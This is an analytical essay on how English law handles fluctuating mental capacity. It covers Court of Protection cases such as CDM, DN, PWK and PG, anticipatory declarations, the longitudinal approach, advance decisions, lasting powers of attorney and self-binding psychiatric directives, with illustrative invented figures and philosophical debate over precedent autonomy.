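Even without a regress, assessment takes a lot of time. The psychologist spent ten hours with CC in a single day, after receiving a 27-page letter of instruction, and the proceedings took two years. A doctor writing for the British Geriatrics Society describes a smaller waste of time, in which a health authority refused to consider an application for a patient's care funding until the medical team had formally assessed the patient's capacity to understand that someone was making it.

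Dividing decisions finely can also produce results that are hard to put into practice. Chambers and Partners, a legal directory, published an account of a 2025 case about W, a 32-year-old woman with a learning disability. The judge found that she could decide to have sex and to marry, but everyone agreed that she could not decide whom to spend time with. 39 Essex Chambers explain that marriage concerns status and obligations, whereas contact may depend on facts about a particular person, so the two findings do not contradict each other. But W's carers have to respect her right to a sexual relationship while someone else decides whether she may meet the man involved.

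Ruth's weekly spending shows what is lost at either extreme. Suppose she has £150 a week. If an assessor treats her spending as a single matter, she has to know roughly what comes in, which bills are due and how much she has spent since Monday. She loses track by Wednesday, so she fails the assessment and someone else takes over all her spending, even on a newspaper.

Now suppose the assessor treats the week as ten purchases, among them groceries, a haircut and a present for her sister. Ruth knows what each thing is and what it costs, so the assessor finds that she has capacity for all ten. Each costs £20, so by Sunday she has spent £200 and cannot pay for her gas. All ten findings were correct, but nobody asked whether she could keep to a budget. Judges face a similar choice between one "macro-decision" and many "micro-decisions" when a patient has to manage an illness every day.

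At half an hour each, the ten assessments would also take five hours a week. If the assessor is right 95 per cent of the time and the mistakes are independent, the chance of getting all ten right is about 60 per cent.

CC's council used the same reasoning about money. It argued that small sums add up, so a person needs essentially the same understanding to manage pocket money as all their finances. Theis accepted that CC could not manage his finances as a whole, because he would probably spend everything and leave his bills unpaid. But she found that he could manage small amounts once his other commitments had been met, which was already how his money was handled. The same arrangement would suit Ruth. If her daughter pays the gas bill on Monday and gives her what remains, Ruth can spend it without an assessment of each purchase, and the worst she risks is running out of money before the weekend.

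## What does the law do when capacity comes and goes?

English law's long-standing and workable approach to a single decision, such as Ruth's about the care home, is to assess the person's capacity at the moment they act. A will can therefore be valid if its maker wrote it in a lucid interval, when the illness had lifted.

It was difficult to prove that a lucid interval had occurred. In *Cartwright v Cartwright*, an English case of 1793, a woman with a severe mental illness had asked for pen and paper. Her attendants untied her hands and watched her pace the room and throw drafts on the fire. The will she finished was orderly and sensible, and the judge treated it as proof that she had been lucid, since it was "a rational act rationally done". He may well have been right, but he inferred her lucidity from the will itself. If she had written an eccentric will when she was equally lucid, the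 court might have rejected it.

*Parker v Felgate* (1883) took the principle further. A widow gave her solicitor instructions for a will while she was well enough to decide, but fell into a coma before she could sign it. She could be roused only briefly and could no longer have followed the will's terms. The court upheld the will because she had understood, when roused, that she was executing the will she had asked for. Under this rule, Ruth could instruct a solicitor on a good Tuesday and sign on a bad Thursday, as long as the document matched her instructions.

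The Act's Code of Practice suggests delaying a decision, if possible, until the person has capacity to make it, as the barrister David Lock explains in *Fluctuating capacity, the “longitudinal approach” and practical dilemmas*.

### Decisions that will not wait

In 2012 Sir Mark Hedley, sitting in the Court of Protection, explained why waiting for someone to regain capacity often doesn't help. He found that a man lacked the capacity to manage his affairs, even though a "snapshot" of one of his good spells would have shown that he could. Making a will is a single act, but managing one's affairs is continuous, and its demands "may be unpredictable and may occasionally be urgent", as Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Fluctuating capacity* (2020) quotes him. If a roofer knocks at Ruth's door at dusk, wanting cash for a loose tile, she has to deal with him then, even though she would be clearer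 at another time.

The Act does not set out how to assess people for decisions like these, and the Law Commission pointed out in 2017, in a passage Lock quotes, that the Act does not expressly deal with fluctuating capacity. The Code tells assessors to choose the time of day when a person is most alert, but not how to judge an ability the person needs all the time. Judges have variously left each decision until it came up, described in advance when carers may step in, or treated the person as lacking capacity for the whole period.

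### CDM and her insulin

CDM was a 63-year-old widow who lived alone with dogs and cats she called her "babies". She had a personality disorder and badly controlled diabetes, and had lost a toe and then her lower right leg to the diabetes. She then chose to get about on an upside-down broom rather than a walking stick. An ambulance crew later found her sitting in vomit and faeces, and she ended up in a nursing home, where she asked to go back to her animals. Local Government Lawyer's *The headache of fluctuating capacity* reports that she felt "erased" by her treatment.

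The Official Solicitor, who represented her, wanted the court to settle questions of capacity in advance so that staff would not have to assess her every day. In June 2018 Mr Justice Cohen refused to do so for her diabetes. The illness involves many kinds of decision, some common and some rare, and he saw no way to handle her fluctuating capacity except by deciding whether she had capacity as each issue arose.

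That is faithful to the Act, but the nurse with the insulin still needs a way to tell whether CDM has capacity that morning. According to Mental Health Law Online's *Royal Borough of Greenwich v CDM* (2018), Cohen accepted a psychiatrist's evidence that CDM had capacity when she made appropriate decisions and lacked it when she made "manifestly inappropriate" ones. On that approach, her consent to insulin would count but her refusal probably would not. The barristers at 39 Essex Chambers who wrote the Local Government Lawyer article thought this came very close to the outcome test that the Law Commission had rejected. They were right, but the judge's approach is understandable, because the psychiatrist had said that the only way to test CDM's capacity was to ask whether her decision was reasonable, and nobody had offered the court a better way to tell.

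Events in the following months showed the opposite danger. The second judgment about her, *Royal Borough of Greenwich v CDM* (Newton, 2019), describes how CDM went to hospital from a new care home about sixteen times. On many other occasions professionals strongly advised her to go, but ambulance crews judged that she had the capacity to refuse. By 24 October 2018 she had been vomiting green bile for two days. She could not sit up, barely responded to anyone, and had a blood sugar level too high to record. A crew had come the day before and left without her because of its assessment of her capacity. Her carers had been advised not to call an ambulance if she refused to go.

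Most people with fluctuating capacity never go to court, so it is usually carers who use this method. Section 5 of the Act protects a carer who takes reasonable steps to find out whether the person lacks capacity, reasonably believes that she does, and acts in her best interests. *Fluctuating capacity in context* (Scott and Ruck Keene, 2021) distinguishes three cases. If the person lacks capacity, the carer may act on a reasonable belief that she does. If she has capacity and agrees, the carer may act on her consent. If she has capacity and refuses, the carer must normally stop, and may be committing an assault by continuing. However, a refusal can look the same to the carer whether or not the person has capacity.

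### Orders that describe the bad moments

An anticipatory declaration is a court order that sets out in advance what others may lawfully do if a person loses capacity in described circumstances. DN's case is an example. He was twenty-five, with severe autism and an anxiety disorder, and could think clearly except during what everyone called his "meltdowns". 39 Essex Chambers' *Wakefield MDC and Wakefield CCG v DN and MN* (2019) explains that he lived in supported housing under a community sentence for public-order offences. The local authority and the NHS wanted power to restrict him on the ground that he was vulnerable. Mr Justice Cobb held that DN could genuinely consent to his care, even though he might go to prison if he refused, and that the High Court should not deprive a man who had capacity of his liberty.

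But all sides, including DN, accepted that he could not weigh information during a meltdown. Cobb therefore declared that DN had capacity to decide about his home and care "except when presenting in a state of heightened arousal and anxiety". A care plan attached to the order described his triggers, and staff could follow it when they reasonably believed he was in that state. They had to use the least restriction that would keep people safe. The order authorised them to detain him for brief periods and protected them from civil claims.

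R's case involved one foreseeable crisis. She had bipolar disorder with psychotic episodes and was detained in a psychiatric hospital. Quarterly Medical Law Review's *Guys and St Thomas’ NHS Foundation Trust v R* (2020) reports that her doctors agreed she could make decisions about her pregnancy and the birth. But they saw a substantial risk that she would lose capacity during labour, and feared that she might then refuse a caesarean. Hayden decided the case in January 2020, when she was one day short of forty weeks pregnant (Mental Capacity Law and Policy, *Contingencies, capacity and Caesarean sections*). He declared that doctors could perform a caesarean if she lost capacity.

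The judge had to find a legal basis for that order while R could still decide for herself. Mental Health Law Online's *Guy's and St Thomas' NHS Foundation Trust v R* summarises his solution. Section 16 of the Act lets the court make decisions only for people who already lack capacity. Section 15, which lets it make declarations, has no such limit, but a section 15 declaration cannot authorise anyone to deprive R of her liberty. He drew that authority from the inherent jurisdiction, the High Court's residual power to protect people when statute does not provide for them.

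Other judges have been warier. Mrs Justice Lieven refused to make a similar declaration for another hospital because there was only a "small risk" that the woman would lose capacity, and an order might have led staff to override her while she still had capacity. Mental Health Law Online's *Somerset NHS Foundation Trust v Amira* (2023) records Mr Justice Mostyn's view that hospitals wanted "the gold standard of immunity" when Parliament had meant them to rely on provisions like section 5. He also doubted whether the court could make anticipatory declarations, but in *Leicestershire County Council v P* (2024), Theis held that it could.

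P had complex post-traumatic stress disorder and sometimes dissociated so far that she could not decide about her care or about contact with other people. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Anticipatory declarations and supporting P in her wish to protect herself* describes why the judge, Theis, declined to make an anticipatory declaration. Theis considered whether section 5 of the Mental Capacity Act would be enough, whether an order might threaten P's right to make unwise decisions, and whether the evidence clearly described the times when P lacked capacity. The evidence was too vague, because witnesses spoke of P acting unusually, being highly aroused or putting herself at risk, which could describe many situations. The incidents had also become less frequent. P herself wanted staff to protect her when she lacked capacity, and they could put her wishes into a crisis plan without a declaration.

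Theis added that carers would have to make the same assessment of P whether or not the court made an order. Somebody must likewise still decide that DN is having a meltdown. An anticipatory declaration makes that judgement easier only if the order describes the signs well. It does reliably change the legal position afterwards, especially when the plan involves locking a door, but that legal effect may now need to be reconsidered. Community Care's *Alex Ruck Keene talks Cheshire West, the Supreme Court ruling* reports that on 2 June 2026 the Supreme Court overruled its earlier decision on the meaning of deprivation of liberty and held that there is no "acid test" for it. Courts will have to work out again which care plans need this kind of authority.

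The evidence about signs can also weaken under questioning. AW was eighteen, autistic and traumatised, and had repeatedly tried to kill herself. Henke (2025), in *Darlington Borough Council v AW & Ors*, records that courts authorised her detention for about a year, later behind locked doors and windows with two carers present. The psychiatrist in the case, Christopher Ince, wrote that her periods of incapacity were predictable and followed particular events, such as a rupture in a relationship or a threat to her independence. He thought carers with clear criteria and regular training could operate an anticipatory declaration.

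After the psychiatrist gave evidence, all the parties agreed that the court could not make a declaration. It was still not clear enough when AW might lose capacity or when others would have to decide for her. Henke J found that AW had capacity in every area and dismissed the case on 22 May 2025. Carers would have to rely on section 5 in a crisis and apply urgently to the court if that was not enough. A carer on a night shift may be unable to recognise a pattern that a psychiatrist can explain after three interviews. In *Oldham MBC v KZ*, a case about the care of a deaf man, Theis J did make a declaration in 2024, because his carers could plainly tell when he was becoming too distressed to decide (discussed in LexisNexis' *Fluctuating capacity*, 2025).

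### Treating the whole period as one

Under the longitudinal approach, a court judges capacity for a continuing matter over a whole period, so someone who is capable at some moments may count as lacking capacity throughout. Hedley used this approach in July 2019 for PWK, a young man who might well have had capacity when relaxed but lost it when anxious, and many things made him anxious. Hedley doubted Cohen's handling of CDM because he was not sure that the Act allowed a declaration of fluctuating capacity and could not see how carers would apply one.

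The decisions in PWK's case, including where he lived, whom he saw and how he used the internet, came up repeatedly. Hedley found that PWK lacked capacity for all of them. He acknowledged that on this view "the starting point is incapacity", but thought the rules on best interests would protect PWK. The closer PWK was to having capacity when a decision arose, the more weight his carers should give his opinion.

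One of the findings hardly needed the longitudinal approach. PWK had a car through a scheme for disabled people. He could not drive it, and he and his carers disagreed even about his access to it while it was parked. Hedley found that the subject of the car made PWK so anxious that he could not weigh the information about it. Capacity to decide a question does not come and go in any useful sense if raising the question is enough to remove it.

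*A Local Authority v PG & Ors* (Lieven, 2023) presented the harder problem. PG, a thirty-four-year-old woman with an intellectual disability and autism, had run into the road, tried to climb out of a moving taxi, and got into a stranger's car very early one morning. Two carers stayed with her for fifteen hours a day and one through the night. Emergency sirens frightened her because she thought someone was coming to take her away.

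PG's psychologist, Jordan King, had seen her soon after some of these incidents, so he knew more than most experts would about how she was at such times. He thought that she could weigh risks when she was calm, as she usually would be during an assessment, but struggled to when she was agitated. In her encounters with strangers, she had the capacity to make some of her unwise decisions but not others. Somebody would have to talk to her at the time to know which, and alcohol made it even harder to tell. When asked for a general answer about contact, he said that he found it "hard to come down one side or the other".

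PG's lawyers asked for an order like DN's. Lieven said that neither method was correct in general and that the choice depended on how the person lost capacity. PG lost it at home as well as outside, and decisions about care and contact came up regularly and often without warning. Under such an order, her carers would have to make a complicated judgement in the street, and two of them might disagree simply because one had seen more of the episode. Lieven thought the order would fail to protect PG and do very little for her autonomy. She declared that PG lacked capacity to make decisions about care and contact, and told the carers to protect her autonomy as far as they could and to interfere only as much as her safety required.

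The carers still have to watch PG's mood if they are to interfere as little as possible. But if they misread it and stop her going out on a calm afternoon, the declaration makes it much less likely that they have broken the law, so the risk of their mistake now falls on her rather than on them.

### What did the second CDM judgment decide?

CDM's case had meanwhile gone to the Court of Appeal, which was due to consider fluctuating capacity in November 2018. The court sent the question back because no judge had yet made a finding on the new expert evidence. Newton then had to decide whether managing diabetes was one "macro-decision" or a collection of "micro-decisions" about meals, blood tests, insulin and going to hospital.

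Alison Beck, a forensic psychologist, insisted that managing diabetes was one decision, because whether CDM should eat a carrot depended on what she had already eaten and what she would eat later. Beck also asked whether someone who got the micro-decisions right nine tenths of the time should count as able to manage her diabetes. Suppose a person has two insulin injections a day and makes each decision correctly with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others. Her chance of a week without a mistake is 0.9 to the power of 14, or about 23 per cent. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm one mistake would do.

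The Official Solicitor proposed a compromise, with separate findings for diet, blood testing, ordinary treatment and life-saving treatment. Newton preferred a single global finding that CDM lacked capacity. He accepted that her capacity for micro-decisions fluctuated, but said that for the macro-decision the issue of fluctuation "simply does not arise".

Mental Capacity Law and Policy reads this as much closer to Hedley's approach than to Cohen's, and Lieven also treated it as closely related to Hedley's. Lock disagrees. He thinks Newton made a general finding against CDM only because her capacity did not really fluctuate, and would not have made one against a person whose capacity did. In support, he quotes Newton's remark that each treatment must be considered "in its own individual context as opposed to a global context".

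That remark gives Lock only weak support, because it immediately follows a comparison with cancer patients that Newton declined to pursue. The medical evidence supports Lock more strongly. Beck thought that CDM did not fully understand which foods raised and lowered her blood sugar, or the need to eat consistently whatever her mood. Even on her best day, CDM would have lacked capacity on the broad question. Newton therefore did not have to say what should happen to someone who has capacity on that question on good days and lacks it on bad ones, as was the case with PWK and later PG. Newton broadened the subject of the decision, whereas Hedley lengthened the period considered. Both approaches stop a person's good moments from counting, which is probably why people conflate them.

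### Lock's objections

Lock accepts that the longitudinal approach is practical but doubts that it is lawful. His main objection is that it reverses the presumption of capacity. Under Hedley's approach, PG's carers are to start by assuming that she can't decide, so they will inevitably make some decisions for her that a proper assessment would have left to her.

He has other objections that build on this one. A person lacks capacity under the Act only if, "at the material time", an impairment is making them unable to decide. Under section 5, a carer should take reasonable steps to establish capacity for the matter in hand, which is hard to reconcile with relying on a finding made months ago. Carers must consider PG's wishes when they work out her best interests, but this doesn't solve the problem, because if she has capacity, the decision is hers and nobody should be working out her best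 interests.

The evidence rebutted the presumption of capacity for PWK's anxious moments, but everyone agreed that he was not always anxious. It is therefore a weak defence of Hedley to say that a presumption is only a starting point and that the judge found it rebutted on the evidence. A 2014 Court of Appeal decision, which Newton quotes, offers a better defence. The court said that when a decision comes up daily, the inquiry has to be about capacity for decisions of that kind, since nobody can hold a hearing on each one.

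The Supreme Court's comments in JB's case fit Lock's view better. Lord Stephens said that an assessment will ordinarily be general and forward-looking, but that evidence of fluctuation should be "an appropriate qualification" to it. DN's order contains such a qualification, in the words "except when", but PG's declaration does not. Lock also has the stronger case on the wording of the Act. When he wrote, he knew of no Court of Appeal guidance dealing specifically with the problem.

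Lieven gave her answer before Lock published his article, and he acknowledges that nobody had raised these difficulties with her. She relied on the principle that human rights should be practical and not illusory. PG gains nothing from a presumption that her carers can't apply when a stranger is inviting her into his car. Lock concedes that this concern has "real merit", but he does not show how her carers could have operated an order like DN's, and King's evidence suggests that they could not.

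### Calm because of the restrictions

Lock also describes a "catch-22" that remains whichever of these methods is used. Suppose PG's carers stop her from going out alone. She stays calm, and while calm she can understand and weigh the relevant information. But if she has capacity, the Act gives nobody the power to stop her from going out. The carers must lift the restriction, and she may then hear a siren or meet a group of drinkers, become overwhelmed and lose capacity in the middle of a road. The carers may then lawfully intervene, but at that point intervening is most dangerous and least likely to work.

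One way out is to ask more carefully what PG is deciding when she is calm. A foreseeable consequence of going out alone is that she may become unable to look after herself. If she can't understand that even when calm, she lacks capacity for the decision to go out, and the carers have a legal ground to act before she leaves. CDM, for instance, did not understand that her emotions could overwhelm her. If PG does understand the danger and wants to go anyway, her decision is unwise, but the law ought to let her make it. That seems the right result, although carers will find it hard to watch.

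Cobb took a different approach in *Calderdale Metropolitan Borough Council v LS & Anor* (Cobb, 2025), the case of the person who could decide well only under compulsory supervision. Stitch, as he called her, using a name she had given herself, was thirty-one and had microcephaly and a mild intellectual disability. The parties argued over whether to use an anticipatory declaration or the longitudinal approach, but Browne Jacobson, a law firm, reports that Cobb did not think hers a typical case of fluctuation, because she had no periodic episodes of psychosis or distress. He held that decisions made under such compulsion lack self-determination. On that view, calm that exists only because of compulsion does not amount to capacity, so the cycle of gaining and losing capacity never starts. The idea needs a limit, since the Act also requires others to help people decide.

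Lock himself suggests using the inherent jurisdiction, which the High Court has sometimes relied on to protect vulnerable adults who have capacity. He admits that this is far from straightforward. Judges have said they should use it sparingly, and in DN's case Cobb refused to let it justify depriving someone with capacity of their liberty.

### Fifty decisions

Scott and Ruck Keene describe the two mistakes that matter most here. Carers may believe that a person has capacity when she lacks it, and leave her to come to harm, or they may believe that she lacks capacity when she has it, and override a choice she was entitled to make. Some invented figures for Ruth show that, among the three methods, those that make fewer mistakes of one kind make more of the other.

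Suppose Ruth faces 50 decisions about her care in a month, such as whether to take her tablets, let the carer in or go out for a walk. She has capacity for 40 of them and lacks it for 10. If a carer checks her capacity each time and is wrong 10 per cent of the time in either direction, he will override 4 of the 40 and miss her lack of capacity in 1 of the 10. If everyone treats Ruth as incapable for the whole month, they will override all 40 and miss none of the 10.

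Suppose Ruth usually shows a warning sign before she becomes confused, such as asking when her late mother will be home. The sign appears in 9 of the 10 bad moments and 2 of the 40 good ones. A carer who steps in only when he sees it will wrongly override 2 decisions and miss 1 bad moment. The table also includes a carer whose checks are wrong 30 per cent of the time, and a vaguer sign, such as irritability, that appears in 5 of the bad moments and 12 of the good ones.

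| Method | Capable decisions overridden (of 40) | Incapable decisions missed (of 10) | Total if a miss counts as 10 overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check each decision, 10% error | 4 | 1 | 14 |
| Check each decision, 30% error | 12 | 3 | 42 |
| Act on a clear warning sign | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Act on a vague warning sign | 12 | 5 | 62 |
| Treat Ruth as incapable throughout | 40 | 0 | 40 |

In the last column, missing one incapable decision counts as much as overriding ten capable ones. If the sign is clear, acting on it is best and also spares Ruth 50 assessments. If the sign is vague but the checks are good, the carer should check each time. If both are poor, treating Ruth as incapable throughout is slightly better, at 40 against 42 and 62. Lieven's decision about PG makes sense on these terms, because even a psychologist who knew her well could not say with confidence when PG had lost capacity.

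The ranking also depends on how bad a miss is. Treating Ruth as incapable is better than acting on the clear sign only if one miss is worse than 38 overrides, but it is better than acting on the vague sign if one miss is worse than about 6. A skipped tablet may be less bad than 6 overrides, while a walk on a dual carriageway at night may be worse than 38.

These totals are a little unfair to the longitudinal approach, because Hedley and Lieven both told carers to respect the person's wishes where they could. If Ruth's carers went along with 30 of her 40 capable decisions, they would override only 10, though she would have made the other 30 with their permission. They would probably also go along with some of the decisions she made without capacity, instead of overriding all of them.

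Bad moments may also be much rarer or more common than 10 in 50. If Ruth lacks capacity for only 2 of the 50 decisions, treating her as incapable throughout overrides 48. Even the poor checks do far better, with about 14 overrides and fewer than one miss on average. In roughly this situation, Theis and Henke left carers to judge each crisis as it came. If Ruth lacks capacity for 40 of the 50, treating her as incapable throughout overrides only 10, while a carer whose checks are right 90 per cent of the time still misses 4. If one miss counts as much as ten overrides, the longitudinal approach then has a much lower total, 10 against 41. Beck's evidence put CDM in that position, since she thought any capable decisions CDM made about her diabetes were infrequent and impossible to predict.

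## Can a person decide in a good period for the bad ones?

At breakfast Ruth knows roughly what her evenings are like. While she has capacity, she can make some of the evening's decisions in advance and leave instructions for whoever will be with her. A judge can do something similar with an anticipatory declaration, but Ruth can do this without going to court. How much effect her instructions have depends on who decides that a bad period has begun and whether she can cancel them once it has.

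### Refusals and attorneys

Under the 2005 Act, an adult with capacity can make an advance decision refusing a particular treatment in case she later lacks the capacity to refuse it. Ruth might refuse a feeding tube. If she could die without the treatment, she has to put the refusal in writing, sign it before a witness and state that it applies even if her life is at risk. Doctors must respect a valid refusal as if she were refusing the treatment at the time, but she can't use an advance decision to demand treatment.

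The doctor treating Ruth judges whether she has lost capacity and whether the refusal covers what has happened. The refusal does not apply if there are reasonable grounds to think something she did not foresee would have changed her mind. She can withdraw it at any time while she has capacity, even by word of mouth. She can't withdraw it once she loses capacity, but it also becomes invalid if she has done anything clearly inconsistent with it. The Act does not say she must have had capacity when she did so. If a confused patient begs for the tube she once refused, her doctor therefore has to consider whether the refusal is still legally valid.

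Ruth can also make a lasting power of attorney, a registered document that names someone to decide for her. If it covers money, she can let her daughter start at once, even while Ruth can still manage her own money. Her daughter could then manage the portfolio, provided Ruth understands what handing over the power means, which is different from understanding bonds. If the document covers health and welfare, her daughter may make a decision only when Ruth lacks the capacity to make it, or when her daughter reasonably believes she does.

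The daughter can therefore take over at nine at night and step back at ten the next morning. That suits fluctuating capacity well, but the daughter herself judges when her power begins. Ruth can revoke the power only while she has the capacity to do so, which means that dismissing her daughter during a confused evening has no legal effect. The daughter must act in Ruth's best interests. In some legal systems, a surrogate instead works out what the patient would have chosen, a standard that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* calls substituted judgment.

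Psychiatric advance directives tend to face stricter rules and have weaker legal force than directives about physical illness, according to *An International Comparison of Psychiatric Advance Directive Policy* (Gloeckler, Scholten and colleagues, 2025), which compared eleven jurisdictions. German law treats the two alike, while in Victoria, Australia, a psychiatric directive only guides clinicians. In England and Wales, doctors can override a psychiatric directive when they detain a patient under the Mental Health Act. They can do this without finding that she lacks capacity, because detention depends on mental disorder and risk. A statement of wishes isn't binding, so she doesn't need to revoke it. Clinicians weigh it alongside what she says during the crisis.

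### Asking to be overruled

In a self-binding directive, a person consents in advance to admission or treatment that she expects to resist when she is ill. According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a German study, she cannot revoke it in the circumstances for which she wrote it. These directives are also called Ulysses contracts, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens and told them to ignore his pleas to be released.

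*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest survey of patients' views on these directives. In October 2017 the charity Bipolar UK emailed a questionnaire to the 20,134 people on its mailing list, and 932 people who said a professional had diagnosed them with bipolar disorder completed it. One question described a statement that a person wants their care plan respected "even if they no longer agree with it during an episode of illness". Of the 932 respondents, 77 per cent thought such a statement was definitely or probably a good idea, 13 per cent were undecided and 10 per cent were against it.

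The researchers then analysed 565 written explanations, 82 per cent of them from supporters. The 77 per cent is a better guide to opinion in the whole group, because undecided people seldom gave an explanation. Of the supporters who gave one, 89 per cent said that illness distorts their thinking. One supporter already gave staff permission to detain them if necessary, and felt that this gave them back power.

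Of the 65 opponents who gave reasons, about half had practical worries, such as changing their minds while well and forgetting to update the plan. Forty per cent said that their thinking during an episode was still valid, and the same share thought that overruling them would be disrespectful or breach their rights. One enjoyed being manic, got a lot done, and expected a psychiatrist to press for a plan that would put a stop to it. A few, by contrast, trusted the clinicians on the day more than a guess they had made a year earlier.

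The survey shows that many patients want this option, but not how many. Fewer than 6 per cent of the people on the mailing list took part, and they were mostly white, female and well educated. The question opened with the remark that some people think such a statement is a good idea. It didn't mention force or detention, so a person could have said yes while thinking of a drug she wanted to avoid. Most respondents were presumably fairly well when they answered, so the survey mainly recorded what people want when they would sign a directive rather than when others would enforce it.

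*Ulysses looks back* (Stephenson, Scholten and colleagues, 2026) follows one woman through good and bad periods. Jessica (a pseudonym) was a widow in her fifties with two children, and mania had already damaged her work and home life. English law has no special provision for self-binding, so her self-binding document was formally a statement of wishes. In it she asked to be admitted to hospital if she became "psychotically manic", and described her signs of mania: heavy spending, sleeplessness, too much energy and inviting random people into her life.

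Jessica still agreed with the document when she began to relapse. As the mania grew, she rejected it and said she had written it while depressed. Her claim had some basis, since her doctors had postponed the drafting when her mood dropped. But she had finished it after she recovered, and it included a psychiatrist's assessment of her capacity and her own note that her thinking had cleared. She was detained under the Mental Health Act. Almost a year later she stood by what she had written, although the assessment at her home had frightened her and she now asked that the police come only if necessary.

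Jessica is a single case, and she wanted to publicise her story. The least encouraging part is that few people read the document. At least thirteen professionals dealt with her during the crisis, but only two used it, both psychiatrists from a team with links to the research project.

The Mental Health Act 2025 may help with that. Its section on *Advance choice documents* requires NHS bodies in England to arrange for people to get information about these documents and help with writing them. NHS Providers, which represents NHS trusts, says clinicians will have to "have regard" to a document and give a reason if they don't follow it. This should at least get more of the documents read, since clinicians would have to know what a document says to explain why they didn't follow it. They could still refuse a request for admission. In its *Guidance and resources about the Mental Health Act 2025*,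 Camden Council says it does not expect substantial changes before 2027.

Dutch law has gone further by allowing patients, since 2008, to use a self-binding directive to consent in advance to compulsory care. A judge decides whether to authorise that care when the time comes. In *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) interviewed seven patients who had these directives, thirteen professionals and a policy expert. One patient valued hers because she never became dangerous enough for ordinary compulsory admission, however ill she was. The policy expert said that just having a directive sometimes gave people enough peace of mind to continue treatment voluntarily. The interviewees mostly liked the directives, which isn't surprising because the researchers had looked for people with experience of them.

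Very few people use self-binding directives, however. Dwang in de zorg's *Ketenmonitor Wvggz* (2024), an official monitoring report, counts 15,655 court authorisations for compulsory care in 2023. Only about three a month, or roughly one in 435, relied on a self-binding directive. The procedure is part of the problem. In *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands*, Nauta and Meynen describe how an ordinary application passes through a medical director, an independent psychiatrist, a care manager and a public prosecutor before it reaches the judge. A nurse practitioner told van Melle and colleagues about a patient who everyone, including the court, agreed needed treatment at once. The authorisation should have taken three days but did not arrive in time. Mania can develop within days, so the researchers want judges to hear the patient and decide within 24 hours.

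### Which self has authority?

Even a fast court would have to explain why a document a woman signed while calm in March should outweigh her protests in June. Philosophers have mostly discussed this problem in relation to dementia. Their standard example is Margo, a woman with dementia who plainly enjoys her days. Suppose that years ago she signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she ever developed dementia, and that she now has pneumonia.

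The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought doctors should follow the directive. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying music or a good lunch, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life go well as a whole. Margo can no longer think about her life as a whole, but it is still her life, and a long decline may spoil it by her own standards. Dworkin thought the earlier Margo's judgement should still apply because she was the last person who could judge that for her.

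Rebecca Dresser, an American law professor, replied that the patient as she is now has interests of her own and that doctors should protect them. Rutenkroger explains in *Navigating dementia and delirium* that Dresser drew on Derek Parfit's work on personal identity. If being the same person depends on links such as memory and intention, a woman who has lost nearly all of them may not be the person who signed the directive. Dresser's case doesn't depend on this view of identity. In *Advance Care Planning*, a later presentation, she also argues that people signing dementia directives are often poorly informed and bad at predicting what life with dementia will be like.

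The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska questioned Dworkin and Dresser's tendency to assume that a patient like Margo has only experiential interests left. A person can lose track of her life story and still value things, in the sense that she would think it a mistake to stop caring about them. If Ruth one day forgets most of her past but still believes that she ought to look after her sister, that belief expresses a value, not just enjoyment of her sister's company. On Jaworska's view, carers should help her act on that value, even if an old document conflicts with it.

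Dworkin was right that people have a stake in what happens after they stop thinking about it, which is why they make wills. But his argument for letting Margo die requires this stake to outweigh a life she is still enjoying, and he gives too little reason to think it does.

Jessica's case for authority over her later self is much stronger than Margo's. Jessica had been manic several times, so she was predicting from experience. Margo had never had dementia when she signed, and *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia* (Wijsbek, 2022) treats whether anyone can foresee such a life as a problem in its own right. Jessica also recovers. If nobody treats her, the woman who wrote the document comes back to the debts and the lost job. She can then say whether the doctors did the right thing and change the document if they didn't, which the earlier Margo can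 no longer do.

A patient's approval afterwards doesn't prove that treatment was justified, because treatment aims to restore the person most likely to approve of it. Her approval is more persuasive if she also asked for the treatment beforehand. Recovery wouldn't settle the question for the respondent who liked being manic, but he doesn't have to agree to treatment in advance.

Ruth is somewhere between them. At breakfast she could write that her carers should keep her indoors after dark however much she protests, and the next morning she could tell them whether they had been right to. English law would treat the instruction as evidence of her wishes, not as a binding order. But as her dementia advances, her mornings will get worse, and at some point she will no longer be able to review the instruction. It will then be a directive like Margo's. She would be wise to ask someone to reconsider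 it every few months.

### Acting too early

Self-binding is most useful early in an episode, before the patient has emptied her bank account, but she may still have capacity then, in which case her refusal of treatment is valid. Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues (2023), in *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice*, reviewed 50 articles and found that many did not make clear which refusals a directive should override. Some directives would apply only once the patient lacks capacity, while others would also override a refusal she has the capacity to make. Critics compare the second kind to selling oneself into slavery, a contract that John Stuart Mill thought void because it gives up the freedom that is supposed to justify it.

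Limiting directives to patients who lack capacity answers the comparison with slavery, but someone still has to recognise when a patient has lost capacity. Gergel and the psychiatrist Gareth Owen have proposed that patients describe the signs themselves, as Jessica did. This should help a doctor who has never met the patient and can't tell, for example, whether she normally talks fast.

In the British survey, only 12 of the 565 people who gave reasons worried that they might still have capacity when others acted on the directive. Gergel and colleagues take this, and the many descriptions of a distinct shift in thinking, as a sign that the change is usually clear. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people were remembering whole episodes, and an episode can be unmistakable in hindsight even if its start was unclear. A Dutch patient whose directive allowed for "a bit of excitement"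 said it was hard to tell when excitement became the start of mania.

It also matters which signs a directive treats as evidence of lost capacity. A psychologist told van Melle and colleagues about a directive that called for immediate admission if the patient developed manic symptoms or reduced or stopped her medication. People with capacity often stop taking drugs because of side effects. If stopping counts as proof that she can't decide about her medication, the directive applies the outcome test, even though she wrote it herself, because no decision to stop could count as a capable one.

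Even well-chosen signs will often mislead if the bad periods are rare. Suppose a woman loses capacity to mania for two weeks a year, and her signs appear in 90 per cent of those weeks and in 5 per cent of the other 50, perhaps because she has a new baby and isn't sleeping. In an average year, the signs will appear in 1.8 manic weeks and 2.5 ordinary ones. If staff treated her whenever they saw the signs, they would treat her more often when she was well than when she was ill. If a clinician assessed her each time and was wrong one time in ten, staff would treat her wrongly in about 0.25 weeks a year and rightly in about 1.6.

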